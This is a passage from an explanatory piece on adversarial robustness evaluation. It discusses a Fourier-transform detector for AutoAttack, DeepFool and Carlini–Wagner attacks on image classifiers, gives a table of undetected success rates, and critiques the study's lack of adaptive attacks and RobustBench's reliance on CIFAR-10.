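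Lorenz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack at ε = 8, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, is unrealistically strong because it changes images so much that a simple detector catches the attacks, which would therefore rarely succeed in practice. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image into wave patterns of different widths and directions. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learns to tell attacked images from clean ones by the strength of each pattern. A second version also examines the network's internal features.

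The table shows each attack's success rate multiplied by the share of adversarial images that the detector missed, for a standard network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 128×128 pixels.

| Attack | Undetected successes, image only | Undetected successes, with internal features |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, ε = 8 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 4 | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 2 | 41.0% | 1.0% |
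| AutoAttack, ε = 1 | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| DeepFool | 51.7% | 46.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.3% | 53.3% |

All of these attacks fooled the network on at least 98% of images, so the differences come almost entirely from the detector. Tossing a coin would miss half of the adversarial images. The image-only detector is barely better than that against AutoAttack at ε = 1, and neither version is much use against DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner.

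False alarms matter too. Lorenz and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. If their test set held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the scores at ε = 8 imply that the image-only detector flags about a third of clean photographs, while the version with internal features flags about 3%, making it far more practical.

The larger problem is that the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that fools both, but the study reports no such test. Its detection rates therefore have the same weakness as the first results for quilting.

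The networks in the study were undefended. DeepFool is hard to detect on a standard network because a tiny change to the image is enough to cause a misclassification. On an adversarially trained network, it would need a much larger change, which might be easier to detect. The comparison of attacks may therefore not hold for the defended models that RobustBench ranks.

AutoAttack also isn't designed to evade detectors. It tests whether any change within the budget causes an error, and a common budget lets researchers compare classifiers whether or not a real attacker would use all of it. Lorenz and colleagues correctly point out that the resulting accuracy doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against a complete system with a detector. The test is still useful, because a designer who relies on a detector can measure its benefit separately, using an attack that takes the detector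 into account.

The objection about image size is more serious for the leaderboard. Most published results use CIFAR-10's 32×32 images, and the celebrity experiment shows how differently the same ε can affect larger images. A high rank on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a defence would work for a ResNet-50 on full-size photographs.
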